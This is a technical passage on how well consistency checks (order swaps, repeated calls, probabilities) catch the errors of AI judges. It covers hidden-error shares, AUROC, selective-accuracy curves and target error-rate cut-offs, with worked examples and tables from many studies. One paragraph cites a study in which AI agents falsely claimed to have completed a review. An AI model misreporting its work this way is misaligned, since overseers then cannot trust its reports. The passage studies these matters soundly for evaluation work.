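The hidden share at a threshold of 80% agreement also follows from Ding's results on GPQA. It was about 71% for GPT-4.1, 47% for GPT-4.1 mini, 42% for GPT-4.1 nano, and 39% for GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most and also had the highest hidden share.

Reasoning doesn't always lower the hidden share. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned the reasoning mode of the same models on and off across five benchmarks and almost 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This matters for a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10, because a change from one wrong score to another would have triggered a flag. It makes no difference to a judge choosing between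 two answers without ties, because two wrong verdicts on the same pair are always identical.

### Hidden shares of real judges

Few papers on AI judges report the hidden share, but many report enough to calculate it. All it takes is a swap check with two possible verdicts and two published numbers: C, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and P, the share on which it picks the right answer in both orders. Stable errors are then C − P, and flipped pairs contribute half an error each, so:

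base error rate = (1 + C) ÷ 2 − P

hidden share = (C − P) ÷ ((1 + C) ÷ 2 − P)

In the worked example, C is 88% and P is 79%, which gives 9% ÷ 15%, or 60%.

The main risk is putting the wrong kind of accuracy into the formula. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy" for P, while *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses it for accuracy in a single random order and calls P "pair accuracy". Using the second paper's single-order figure for GPT-4.1 as P would give a hidden share of 63% instead of 73%. The second paper reports both figures, so the formula can be checked against them. On one of its benchmarks, the formula predicts a base error rate of 37.2%, and the measured rate was 37.1%.

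P alone doesn't determine the hidden share. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses P to compare judges trained on the outputs of older and newer models. A judge with a P of 79% could have flipped on all of the remaining pairs, for a hidden share of 0%, or been wrong both times on all of them, for a hidden share of 100%.

Xu and colleagues tested judges on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs of responses in which one reaches the correct answer and the other doesn't. The formula gives the last two columns.

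| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders | Base error rate | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 20.7% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 82.9% | 69.4% | 22.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9% | 58.5% | 27.9% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 59.7% | 31.2% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 45.3% | 41.5% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50.5% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 45% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would make fewer errors on the same pairs. Still, a swap check would have missed more than half of the errors of every judge in the table except GPT-4.1 nano, which picked the same answer in both orders only about as often as random guessing would. The hidden share doesn't rank the judges by quality, since GPT-4.1 and o1 have almost the same share but GPT-4.1 makes 1.5 times as many errors.

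### When training or prompting removes the flips

Developers often try to fix inconsistency, but doing so can leave the errors in place. Xu and colleagues trained a small judge, CompassJudger-7B, with a reinforcement learning method that treats the two orders of a pair as the same problem. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders rose from 68.9% to 81.1%, and the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 49.1% to 56.9%.

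Most of the gain in the second figure comes from the judge flipping less often, not from better accuracy. For every 100 pairs, about 12 stopped flipping, and the judge got roughly 8 more right both times and 5 more wrong both times. Averaged over the two orders, its error rate fell only from 35.3% to 33.7%, or fewer than six pairs out of 350, while the hidden share rose from 56% to 72%. On ReasoningJudgeBench the hidden share rose from 66% to 78%, and the error rate again fell by less than two points.

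The trained judge is more convenient because one call now gives much the same result as two. But a swap check would now catch fewer of its mistakes.

Jwa and colleagues tried to improve a GPT-4.1 judge without training it. In their method, Learning While Evaluating, the judge maintains instructions for itself and revises them as it works through the pairs. A selective version first runs a swap check, keeps the verdicts on stable pairs and applies the method only to pairs whose verdicts flipped. They compared both versions with TextGrad, an existing method that uses labelled examples to improve a prompt before evaluation begins. The results below are for VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs of answers to questions about images.

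| Method | Same verdict in both orders | Stable errors | Base error rate | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 80.1% | 27.2% | 37.2% | 73% |
| Selective version | 94.0% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 91% |
| Learning While Evaluating | 80.5% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 62% |
| TextGrad | 74.9% | 13.4% | 26.0% | 52% |

The selective version made the judge much more consistent and removed some errors, but it couldn't correct the 27.2% of pairs that the judge had already got wrong twice. It also added a few stable errors, presumably because some flipped pairs settled on the wrong answer in the second attempt. The two methods that reconsidered every pair cut the stable errors almost in half. One of them, TextGrad, left the judge less consistent than it was at the start, so it would have ranked last in a comparison by flip rate.

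The selective version and the full method have almost the same share right in both orders (64.8% and 64.6%), so that measure hides most of this difference. The results were different on the paper's other benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, where the selective version had the lowest error rate. Its error rate was 16.6% and its hidden share was 84%, compared with 18.5% and 63% for the fixed prompt. Revising only the flipped pairs can therefore be a good choice, particularly at about a third of the cost of the full method, but the swap check then misses almost all of the judge's remaining errors.

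### Judges that hardly ever flip

When a judge rarely changes its verdict, a repeat check flags almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol flipped on 1.8% of items in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, and about 96% of its errors were in stable verdicts, if the labels are right and ties are ignored.

Ayyagari ran the same ten-run test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude judges. The study has no gold labels, so the hidden shares in the table assume a base error rate of 15% and two possible verdicts.

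| Judge and benchmark | Flip rate between two runs | Items that changed at least once in ten runs | Hidden share in a two-call check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Arena-Hard | 0.13% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Arena-Hard | 3.57% | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 4.94% | 12.5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.71% | 24% | 68% |

The judges could also declare a tie, so both verdicts on a flipped item might be wrong, and the real hidden shares could be somewhat lower. The effect is small for Haiku, since two calls would miss 99% of its errors even if every flipped verdict were wrong. Ten calls would miss at least 97%, because its verdicts changed on only 0.4% of the items.

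Ayyagari notes that the provider may have reused stored replies for some repeated prompts, which would make every judge look more consistent than it is. If so, the true flip rates are higher, but they would have to be many times higher for a repeat check to catch a useful share of Haiku's errors.

For Gemini, ten runs flag two and a half times as many items as two runs do. About a quarter of the items that changed had one dissenting verdict out of ten, and half had three or more. The items that changed look more like the 160 uncertain items in the ten-call example than like easy items with one stray verdict, so a reviewer would probably find a fair number of errors among them. The other 87.5% of items got the same verdict all ten times. If the judge's overall error rate is 15%, some of its errors must be among these stable items, because the items that changed could contribute at most 12.5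 errors per 100 verdicts.

A swap check usually flags more. *CodeHOI* (2026), which tests how well models write code for simulated hand movements, had four recent judges compare the same 120 pairs of results in both orders. The judges changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs (the highest was Claude Opus 5.5). If every change was from one result to the other, one of the two verdicts was wrong each time, so the check exposed errors in 6–10% of verdicts. The total number of errors is unknown without gold labels. If Opus 5.5 had a 25% error rate on these pairs, 60% of its errors would be hidden.

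A judge can also pass a swap check because of how it is built. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a model that compares answers using embeddings (numerical representations of text) instead of writing out a verdict. The order of the answers barely affects its scores, and its verdict flipped three times in the whole test (0.02%), each time when the two scores were exactly tied. But it chose the right answer on only 47.5% of pairs in JudgeBench and 50.8% in RM-Bench, two sets of judging tasks, which is no better than guessing. About half of its verdicts were wrong, and the swap check would have flagged almost none of those errors.

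## AUROC: how well inconsistency ranks wrong verdicts above right ones

A check that flagged every verdict would have a hidden share of zero, but it would be useless because the reviewer would have to read everything. A fair evaluation also has to include the number of correct verdicts that the check flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) combines both counts in one number.

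AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher inconsistency score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the same formula for confidence scores, where the right answer should score higher. An AUROC of 1 means every wrong verdict ranks above every right one, and a random ranking would average 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong verdicts tend to have lower inconsistency scores than right ones.

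### From two shares to one number

In the example of 1,000 pairs, a swap check gives each flipped verdict a score of 1 and each stable verdict a score of 0. With 150 wrong verdicts and 850 right ones, there are 127,500 ways to pick one of each:

| Wrong verdict | Right verdict | Combinations | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Stable | 47,400 | 1 |
| Flipped | Flipped | 3,600 | ½ |
| Stable | Stable | 71,100 | ½ |
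| Stable | Flipped | 5,400 | 0 |

The credits add up to 84,750, and dividing by 127,500 gives an AUROC of 0.665. For any yes/no flag, the same sum simplifies to:

AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of errors flagged − share of correct verdicts flagged)

Here the check flags 40% of the errors (60 of 150) and 7.1% of the correct verdicts (60 of 850), so the AUROC is ½ × (1 + 0.400 − 0.071), again 0.665. The formula doesn't depend on how many calls produced the flag. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, where models answered questions instead of judging, the check flagged 39.8% of the errors and 7.5% of the correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.66.

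Ties make up 59% of the combinations in the table, so the result depends heavily on how much credit they get. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that if ties get no credit, the AUROC of a yes/no flag is the share of errors flagged times the share of correct verdicts left unflagged. In the worked example that is 0.40 × 0.93, or 0.37, which would make a useful check look worse than random. Most of the software that Muschelli tested gives ties half credit, including scikit-learn in Python and the common R packages. One command in the statistics package Stata gives them no credit, and it returned 0.364 on the same data for which the other programs returned 0.604. Muschelli recommends that studies state how they treat ties.

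Muschelli also objects to how ROC curves are usually drawn for yes/no flags. An ROC curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct verdicts flagged as the flagging threshold changes. A yes/no flag has only one threshold, so it produces a single point, but software normally joins that point to the corners with straight lines, as if other thresholds existed. A reviewer with time for more than the 120 flipped pairs can only pick at random from the 880 stable ones.

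### The closed form for two calls

With two calls and two possible verdicts, half of the verdicts on flipped items are wrong. If d is the flip rate and e is the base error rate, the check therefore flags d/2e of the errors and d/2(1 − e) of the correct verdicts. Putting these into the formula for a yes/no flag gives:

AUROC = ½ + (d/4) × (1/e − 1/(1 − e))

For d = 0.12 and e = 0.15, the AUROC of such a check is 0.5 + 0.03 × (6.67 − 1.18), or 0.665. Like the hidden share, it depends only on d and e, so anyone can calculate it from published figures.

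Current judges would have low AUROCs. The median judge tested by Norman and colleagues, with a 9% flip rate and an error rate of 15–21%, would score 0.58–0.62. GPT-6.1 Sol, which flipped on only 1.8% of items, would score 0.51, ignoring ties. With an assumed error rate of 15%, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score 0.502 on identical reruns, because almost every pair of a wrong and a right verdict from that judge is a tie.

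AUROC and the hidden share can rank checks differently. The table applies the closed form to four of the judges Xu and colleagues tested on ReasoningJudgeBench.

| Judge | Flip rate | Hidden share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 51% | 0.65 |
| o1 | 12.5% | 70% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 71% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 49.5% | 45% | 0.55 |

GPT-4.1 nano has the lowest hidden share, but its swap check flags half of all items to expose 55% of its errors. Flagging the same number of items at random would expose 50%. Its AUROC is the lowest because the check also flags 45% of its correct verdicts.

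Even a perfect two-call check has an AUROC below 1, because each flipped pair contributes a correct verdict as well as a wrong one. If a swap check exposed every error of a judge with a 15% error rate, the judge would flip on 30% of pairs and never be wrong in both orders, and the AUROC would be 0.91. For a check that repeats the identical prompt, the flip rate can't exceed 2 × e × (1 − e), where e is the error rate. This limits the AUROC to 1 − e, the judge's accuracy, or 0.85 here. So an AUROC of 0.7 is a better result for a two-call check than for a method that could reach 1.

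### Scores finer than a flag

A flag gives all flipped items one score and all stable items another, so items within each group are tied. Scores with more levels break some of those ties, which can improve the ranking.

In the ten-call example, the judge's majority verdict is wrong on 12% of the items with a nine-to-one vote and on half of those with a five-to-five vote. Flagging every item with any dissent treats these two groups alike and gives an AUROC of 0.68. Ranking items by the number of dissenting votes raises the AUROC to 0.71 without any extra calls.

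*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to turn repeated verdicts into an inconsistency score for models that grade students' work. Suppose a judge scores two essays from 1 to 5, ten times each. The first essay gets six 4s and four 3s. The second gets six 4s and one each of 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| Inconsistency score | First essay | Second essay |
|---|---|---|
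| Number of different grades | 2 | 5 |
| Share of calls that differ from the most common grade | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entropy (how spread out the grades are) | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| One minus the gap between the two most common grades | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Entropy ranks the second essay as more doubtful, while the gap score ranks the first that way. The share of grades that differ from the most common one is the same for both essays. Which of the three scores gives the best AUROC depends on whether the judge's errors tend to come with a near-even split between two grades or with grades scattered across several.

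The choice of score matters much less for a judge with only two possible verdicts, because the last three scores all rise as the vote gets closer to even. They therefore rank the items in the same order and have the same AUROC. The number of different grades becomes equivalent to the yes/no flag. Li and colleagues warn that all such scores can swing widely when the number of calls is small. For example, five calls with two options can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

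Probabilities offer a finer scale. Before a judge writes "A" or "B", the model assigns a probability to each, and some models make these probabilities available. A judge that picks A with a probability of 0.51 gives the same verdict as one that picks it with 0.99, but is far less confident.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* compares the two approaches on panels of different models that each vote once, rather than on repeated calls to one judge. It scores each item both by the entropy of the votes and by the entropy of the panel's average probability, and tests how well each score ranks wrong majority verdicts above right ones.

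| Benchmark | Judges in panel | AUROC, votes | AUROC, average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 0.667 | 0.728 |
| MMLU | 17 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 0.585 | 0.623 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 0.523 | 0.553 |

Probabilities did better on all five benchmarks, by 0.03–0.06. The last row is weak evidence because each test used only 40 items, with about eight errors. The paper's method, SCUR, did better still (0.63–0.79). It also measures how far each judge departs from what the other judges' responses predict and, where the data allow, how much the verdicts depend on answer order and rubric.

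### Two kinds of error behind one number

In the worked example, the overall AUROC of 0.665 is the average of the AUROCs for two kinds of error, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. The 60 errors on flipped pairs have an AUROC of 0.96 against all 850 correct verdicts, so inconsistency is an excellent guide to them. It is no guide to the 90 stable errors, which have an AUROC of 0.46 because they tie with the 790 stable correct verdicts and rank below the 60 flipped correct verdicts.

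Stable errors have an AUROC of at most 0.5 on the check that defines them, because a verdict that never changes gets the lowest possible inconsistency score. Their AUROC is below 0.5 whenever some correct verdicts flip. Making more calls doesn't remove this limit. In the ten-call example, the 36 errors with a unanimous vote have an AUROC of 0.36, compared with 0.91 for the other 67 errors.

Tan and colleagues found the same split in models that were answering science and trivia questions rather than judging. They used semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. For four models on two datasets, its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36–0.54 on errors that were the same in every sample. An even mix of the two kinds of error would give an AUROC of about 0.67.

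So AUROC can change either because a judge's errors have become easier to rank within the unstable group or because that group has grown. A study can separate these causes by reporting the hidden share next to the AUROC.

Probabilities can sometimes separate wrong verdicts from right ones when votes can't. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested this by comparing wrong and right verdicts only within groups of items that received identical votes, such as a four-to-one split with the same four judges in agreement. Within these groups, any score based on votes alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the entropy of the average probability reached 0.61 and SCUR reached 0.69.

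### Swap agreement against probabilities

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested scores of this kind on single AI judges, using human labels. The judges were four open models: Qwen2.5 in three sizes and Llama 3.1 70B. Each judged 2,000 pairs of answers from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, excluding pairs that humans had called a tie. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning first.

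Swap agreement is the yes/no result of the familiar swap check. The single-call probability is the probability that the judge gave to its verdict in one order. Order-averaged entropy, which the paper introduces, takes the probability that answer A is better in each order, averages the two and calculates the entropy of the result. Three made-up pairs show how it differs from swap agreement:

| Probability of A when A comes first | Probability of A when A comes second | Swap check | Average | Entropy |
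|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | Stable | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | Stable | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | Flipped | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The swap check flags only the third pair. Entropy ranks the second pair as the most doubtful because the judge barely preferred A in either order. In the third pair, the judge strongly preferred A in one order and was close to undecided in the other.

The table gives the AUROC of each score on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, in that order.

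| Judge | Swap agreement | Single-call probability | Order-averaged entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.656 / 0.673 / 0.695 | 0.658 / 0.727 / 0.709 | 0.685 / 0.744 / 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.679 / 0.704 / 0.680 | 0.704 / 0.739 / 0.697 | 0.777 / 0.809 / 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.706 / 0.768 / 0.716 | 0.706 / 0.799 / 0.732 | 0.729 / 0.822 / 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.717 / 0.726 / 0.720 | 0.741 / 0.752 / 0.735 | 0.744 / 0.761 / 0.736 |

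Swap agreement had an AUROC of 0.66–0.77. The probability from a single call matched it in one cell and beat it in the other eleven, although it needs half as many calls. Order-averaged entropy beat swap agreement in all twelve cells, by 0.02 to 0.11.

Swap agreement and order-averaged entropy can be compared directly because both apply to the same deployed verdict, the answer with the higher average probability across the two orders. The single-call probability applies to the verdict from one order, so it ranks a different set of errors. For Qwen2.5 7B on RewardBench, the single-call verdict was wrong on 24.3% of pairs and the order-averaged verdict on 19.3%. Averaging corrected about a fifth of the errors, perhaps the easiest ones to rank, so the AUROC of the order-averaged score may understate the benefit of the second call.

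For Llama 3.1 70B, order-averaged entropy improved AUROC by less than 0.01 over the single-call probability on every benchmark. With that judge, the second call would barely improve the ranking, although it would make verdicts 0.8–1.4 percentage points more accurate.

The pattern was less regular in the paper's additional tests. On JudgeBench, a harder set, swap agreement beat the single-call probability for both judges tested, but all three scores were between 0.56 and 0.60. With Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, the single-call probability had the highest AUROC on two of the three main benchmarks. Order-averaged entropy also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, so their users have to rely on votes.

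Calling the judge more times didn't always rank verdicts better than the two-call swap agreement check. One baseline called the judge five times with different worked examples in the prompt and counted the majority. Badshah and colleagues ran it on the two smaller Qwen judges, and its AUROC was lower than swap agreement's in five of six comparisons.

Another baseline drew five samples from the same prompt at temperature 0.7. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the majority vote was right on 84.3% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for the order-averaged verdict. But agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than the order-averaging method's, and it was at or below chance in five of six cells. This could happen if voting corrected most of the verdicts that varied, which would leave mainly unanimous errors. The paper doesn't test that explanation, and a ten-point gain is large for resampling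 alone, so the set-ups may have differed in some other way.

When the prompt also asked the judges for a confidence score from 0 to 1, that score ranked wrong verdicts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45–0.50. On RewardBench, however, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B was closer to its real accuracy than any other score in the comparison. Both results are possible because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, while calibration measures whether their values match the judge's accuracy. For example, a judge that is right 87% of the time and reports 0.87 on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't rank the verdicts.

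### Judges that reason before the verdict

The good results for single-call probabilities come from judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning first. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) used JudgeBench to test seven judges that do write out their reasoning first. The AUROC of the highest token probability was 0.44–0.51 for five of them, 0.60 for the sixth and 0.64 for the seventh. A likely reason is that the verdict follows from the reasoning the judge has just written, so the model gives it a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound.

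Semantic entropy, which compares several complete replies, had a higher AUROC than the token probability for all seven judges, at 0.54–0.67. Repeated calls are therefore more useful for a reasoning judge than the results from *SCOPE* suggest, though neither method ranked errors well on this set. Radharapu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict was right. The classifier reached 0.52–0.71 with a single call, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

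### A correlation that looks similar

Rank correlation is another way to measure whether a score tracks error. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.576 between the width of a judge's prediction sets and its error. The paper also studies inconsistent rankings, but this correlation does not involve them.

Four judges, GPT-4o mini and three open models, scored 240 news summaries from the SummEval dataset. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The gold label was the average of three human annotators' scores, rounded to a whole number.

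Gupta and Kumar built the prediction sets with a method called conformal prediction. For each judge and criterion, they measured how far the judge's scores were from the human scores on half of the summaries, then chose a cut-off large enough to cover about 90% of those differences. For each remaining summary, the prediction set contains every score within the cut-off of the judge's score. If the cut-off is 2, a judge's score of 5 gives the set 3, 4 and 5, which has a width of 3, and a score of 3 gives all five possible scores.

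The 0.576 is the correlation between this width and the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score, pooled over 1,918 observations from all four judges and criteria. Gupta and Kumar present width as an indicator of reliability for individual items, but within a single criterion the correlation was only 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

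Most of the pooled figure therefore comes from differences between criteria. The judges' fluency scores were often far from the human ones, which produced large cut-offs and sets that covered nearly the whole scale. Their relevance scores were closer, so those sets were narrower. Set width shows that fluency scores deserve less trust than relevance scores, but it is little help in identifying which relevance scores are wrong.

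Once the cut-off is set, width depends only on the score the judge gave. Nobody asks the judge a second time, so width doesn't measure inconsistency either. Two judges that give a summary similar scores would often get similar widths, however easy the summary was. That could explain why different judges tend to have wide sets for the same summaries, which Gupta and Kumar take as evidence that width reflects how hard a summary is to judge.

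The other half of the study does measure inconsistency, across several items. The judges compared every pair of the eight summaries written for each of 30 articles, and Gupta and Kumar counted cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the summaries have a true ranking, at least one verdict in a cycle must be wrong. On coherence, cycles made up only 0.8–4.1% of all groups of three summaries, but 33–50% of articles had at least one.

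The study doesn't report how well cycles pick out wrong verdicts, so there is no AUROC to compare with those of the swap checks. Compared with a simple count of wins, an algorithm that eliminated every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible brought one judge's ranking on coherence closer to the human ranking, moved another judge's further away, and made no difference for the other two.

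## Accuracy as doubtful verdicts are set aside

AUROC measures the quality of a whole ranking, but anyone using a judge has to pick one cut-off, accept the verdicts above it and handle the rest another way, such as by sending them to a human reviewer. A cut-off's coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and its selective accuracy is the accuracy among them. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every cut-off gives a selective accuracy curve, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the accuracy–coverage curve. Many papers instead plot the error rate among accepted verdicts, which turns the curve upside down, and call the result a risk–coverage curve.

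The curve shows accuracy as verdicts are accepted one at a time, from most to least consistent, and drawing it requires gold labels. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the swap check sorts the verdicts into only two groups, stable and flipped. Accepting all the verdicts gives 85% accuracy at 100% coverage, and accepting only the stable pairs gives 790 right out of 880, or 89.8% at 88% coverage. Between those points, only some of the flipped pairs are accepted. They all have the same score, so the curve shows the accuracy expected from choosing among them at random.

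Two reference curves help in reading a plot of accuracy against coverage. If the order is random, accuracy stays at the judge's overall level at every level of coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this as its baseline. A perfect order puts every right verdict first, so accuracy is 100% until the right verdicts run out at 85% coverage.

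| Coverage | Random order | Swap check | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 89.8% | 100% |
| 88% | 85% | 89.8% | 96.6% |
| 94% | 85% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

At 88% coverage, the swap check gains 4.8 of the 11.6 points that a perfect order would gain.

### Where the curve goes flat

Below 88% coverage, the swap check's accuracy curve is flat because all 880 stable pairs have the same score. Accepting only 500 of them, or 50, means choosing at random, and about one in ten will still be wrong. No threshold can push the error rate of accepted verdicts below the stable error rate, so the check cannot reach 95% accuracy.

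More calls lower this floor but don't remove it. The ten-call example, with the majority vote as the deployed verdict, gives a curve with more steps:

| Verdict accepted if | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 89.7% |
| At least 8 of 10 calls agree | 87% | 92.9% |
| At least 9 agree | 83% | 93.4% |
| All 10 agree | 67% | 94.7% |

The last step sets aside another 156 answers and raises accuracy by only 1.3 points. After that the curve is flat again, because the 36 unanimous errors can't be distinguished by consistency from the correct unanimous verdicts.

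For a steady judge, the flat part covers almost the whole curve. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of its cases, so eight calls can't rank those cases by how doubtful they are. If 15% of its verdicts were wrong and the majority were right in every split case, setting aside all the split cases would raise accuracy only from 85% to about 86%. Most of the split cases (43 of 69) depended on whether an agent had falsely claimed a complete review or had just failed to mention the gap. A clearer rubric might settle those with less work than sending them to a reviewer.

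### The area under the curve

Papers that compare many scoring methods often reduce the curve to one number, most commonly AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. AURC is the error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the worked example it is 0.105, compared with 0.150 for a random order and 0.012 for a perfect one. Excess AURC subtracts the perfect order's value, which leaves 0.093.

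The usual AURC formula, as given in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), assumes that no two items have the same score, but consistency checks produce almost entirely tied scores. If software leaves the 880 stable pairs in the order of the data file, the AURC of the worked example could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.31, depending on where the 90 errors fall in that order. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by using the error rate expected if tied items were in random order. The 0.105 above uses the same method.

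Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for a different reason. An error near the top of the ranking is in the accepted set at almost every cut-off, and it raises the error rate most at high cut-offs, where few verdicts are accepted. Among 1,000 ranked verdicts, an error in first place adds almost 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down. A few confident errors can therefore change which method looks better.

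They found a case of this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One scoring method had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but the other method got the better AURC because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could easily happen with judges, because the gold labels used to test them are often doubtful. Averaging over ties reduces the problem for a yes/no flag, since no single stable error is ranked first, but the problem remains for finer scores such as probabilities.

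Excess AURC has the same flaw, and Traub and colleagues point out that it still depends on the classifier's overall accuracy, even though people use it to measure ranking alone. Both measures also treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC when one accepts much more serious errors. A safety judge that confidently passes a dangerous reply would score the same as one that confidently rejects a harmless reply.

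### AUGRC and the hidden share

As a replacement, Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. The curve's vertical axis shows accepted errors as a share of all items, not just accepted ones. An error ranked first then counts only twice as much as one ranked halfway down.

This axis is closely related to the hidden share. In the worked example, accepting the 880 stable pairs lets through 90 errors, or 9% of all items. Dividing by the base error rate of 15% gives 60%, the hidden share. The same division works at any cut-off:

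hidden share = accepted errors as a share of all items ÷ base error rate

The area is easy to work out by hand. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.09 as coverage goes from 0 to 88%, and in a steeper line from 0.09 to 0.15 over the last 12%:

AUGRC = ½ × 0.88 × 0.09 + 0.12 × (0.09 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.0396 + 0.0144 = 0.054

A random order would give 0.075 and a perfect one 0.011. Dividing 0.054 by the base error rate gives 0.36, the average hidden share over all cut-offs. The share for a random order would be 0.5.

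Traub and colleagues also derive AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

With an AUROC of 0.665 and an accuracy of 0.85, this is 0.335 × 0.85 × 0.15 + ½ × 0.0225, which is again 0.054. In words, it is the chance that, of two verdicts drawn at random, the first is wrong and ranks above the second, with ties counting half. (The paper describes it as the chance that both are wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks the other. That chance is twice as large, 0.108 here.)

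If two checks apply to the same deployed verdicts, the formula makes AUGRC and AUROC rank them identically, but the rankings can differ if the verdicts do. In tests by Badshah and colleagues with Qwen2.5 7B on RewardBench, the single-call probability had a better AUROC than swap agreement (0.727 against 0.673), but averaging the two orders made the verdicts more accurate (80.7% against 75.7%). The formula gives an AUGRC of 0.080 for the single call and 0.070 for the swap, so the swap lets through fewer errors overall, although it is worse at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

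### Choosing a cut-off for a target error rate

A user can also choose an acceptable error rate and look for the cut-off that delivers it. SCOPE, a method from Badshah and colleagues, does this using the judge's order-averaged entropy on a calibration set of human-labelled pairs. For each possible cut-off, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. With a 10% target, a cut-off passes if the number of errors plus one is at most 10% of the accepted verdicts, so a cut-off that accepts 100 verdicts can include at most nine errors. SCOPE uses the loosest cut-off that passes, and if none does, it accepts no verdicts.

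They calibrated on half of each benchmark's 2,000 pairs, tested on the other half and averaged over 1,000 random splits. The error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7–9.9% for all four judges on all three main benchmarks. The table shows coverage and then the hidden share (coverage × accepted error rate ÷ the judge's overall error rate).

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
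| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% / 9% | 59% / 30% | 43% / 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50% / 21% | 89% / 70% | 47% / 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% / 23% | 98% / 91% | 55% / 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% / 23% | 94% / 77% | 58% / 30% |

The same 10% error target produces very different outcomes. On MT-Bench, SCOPE lets through only 9% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors, but a reviewer has to read three quarters of the pairs. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5 32B is wrong on only 10.6% of pairs before any verdicts are set aside, so SCOPE reaches the target by setting aside hardly any, and nine in ten errors get through.

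Stricter targets and harder questions cut coverage sharply. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 2% of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts and 7% of Llama's. The two smaller Qwen judges were wrong about 40% of the time on JudgeBench, and SCOPE accepted 2% and 11% of their verdicts there at the 10% target. Even the verdicts that look safest from these judges include many errors.

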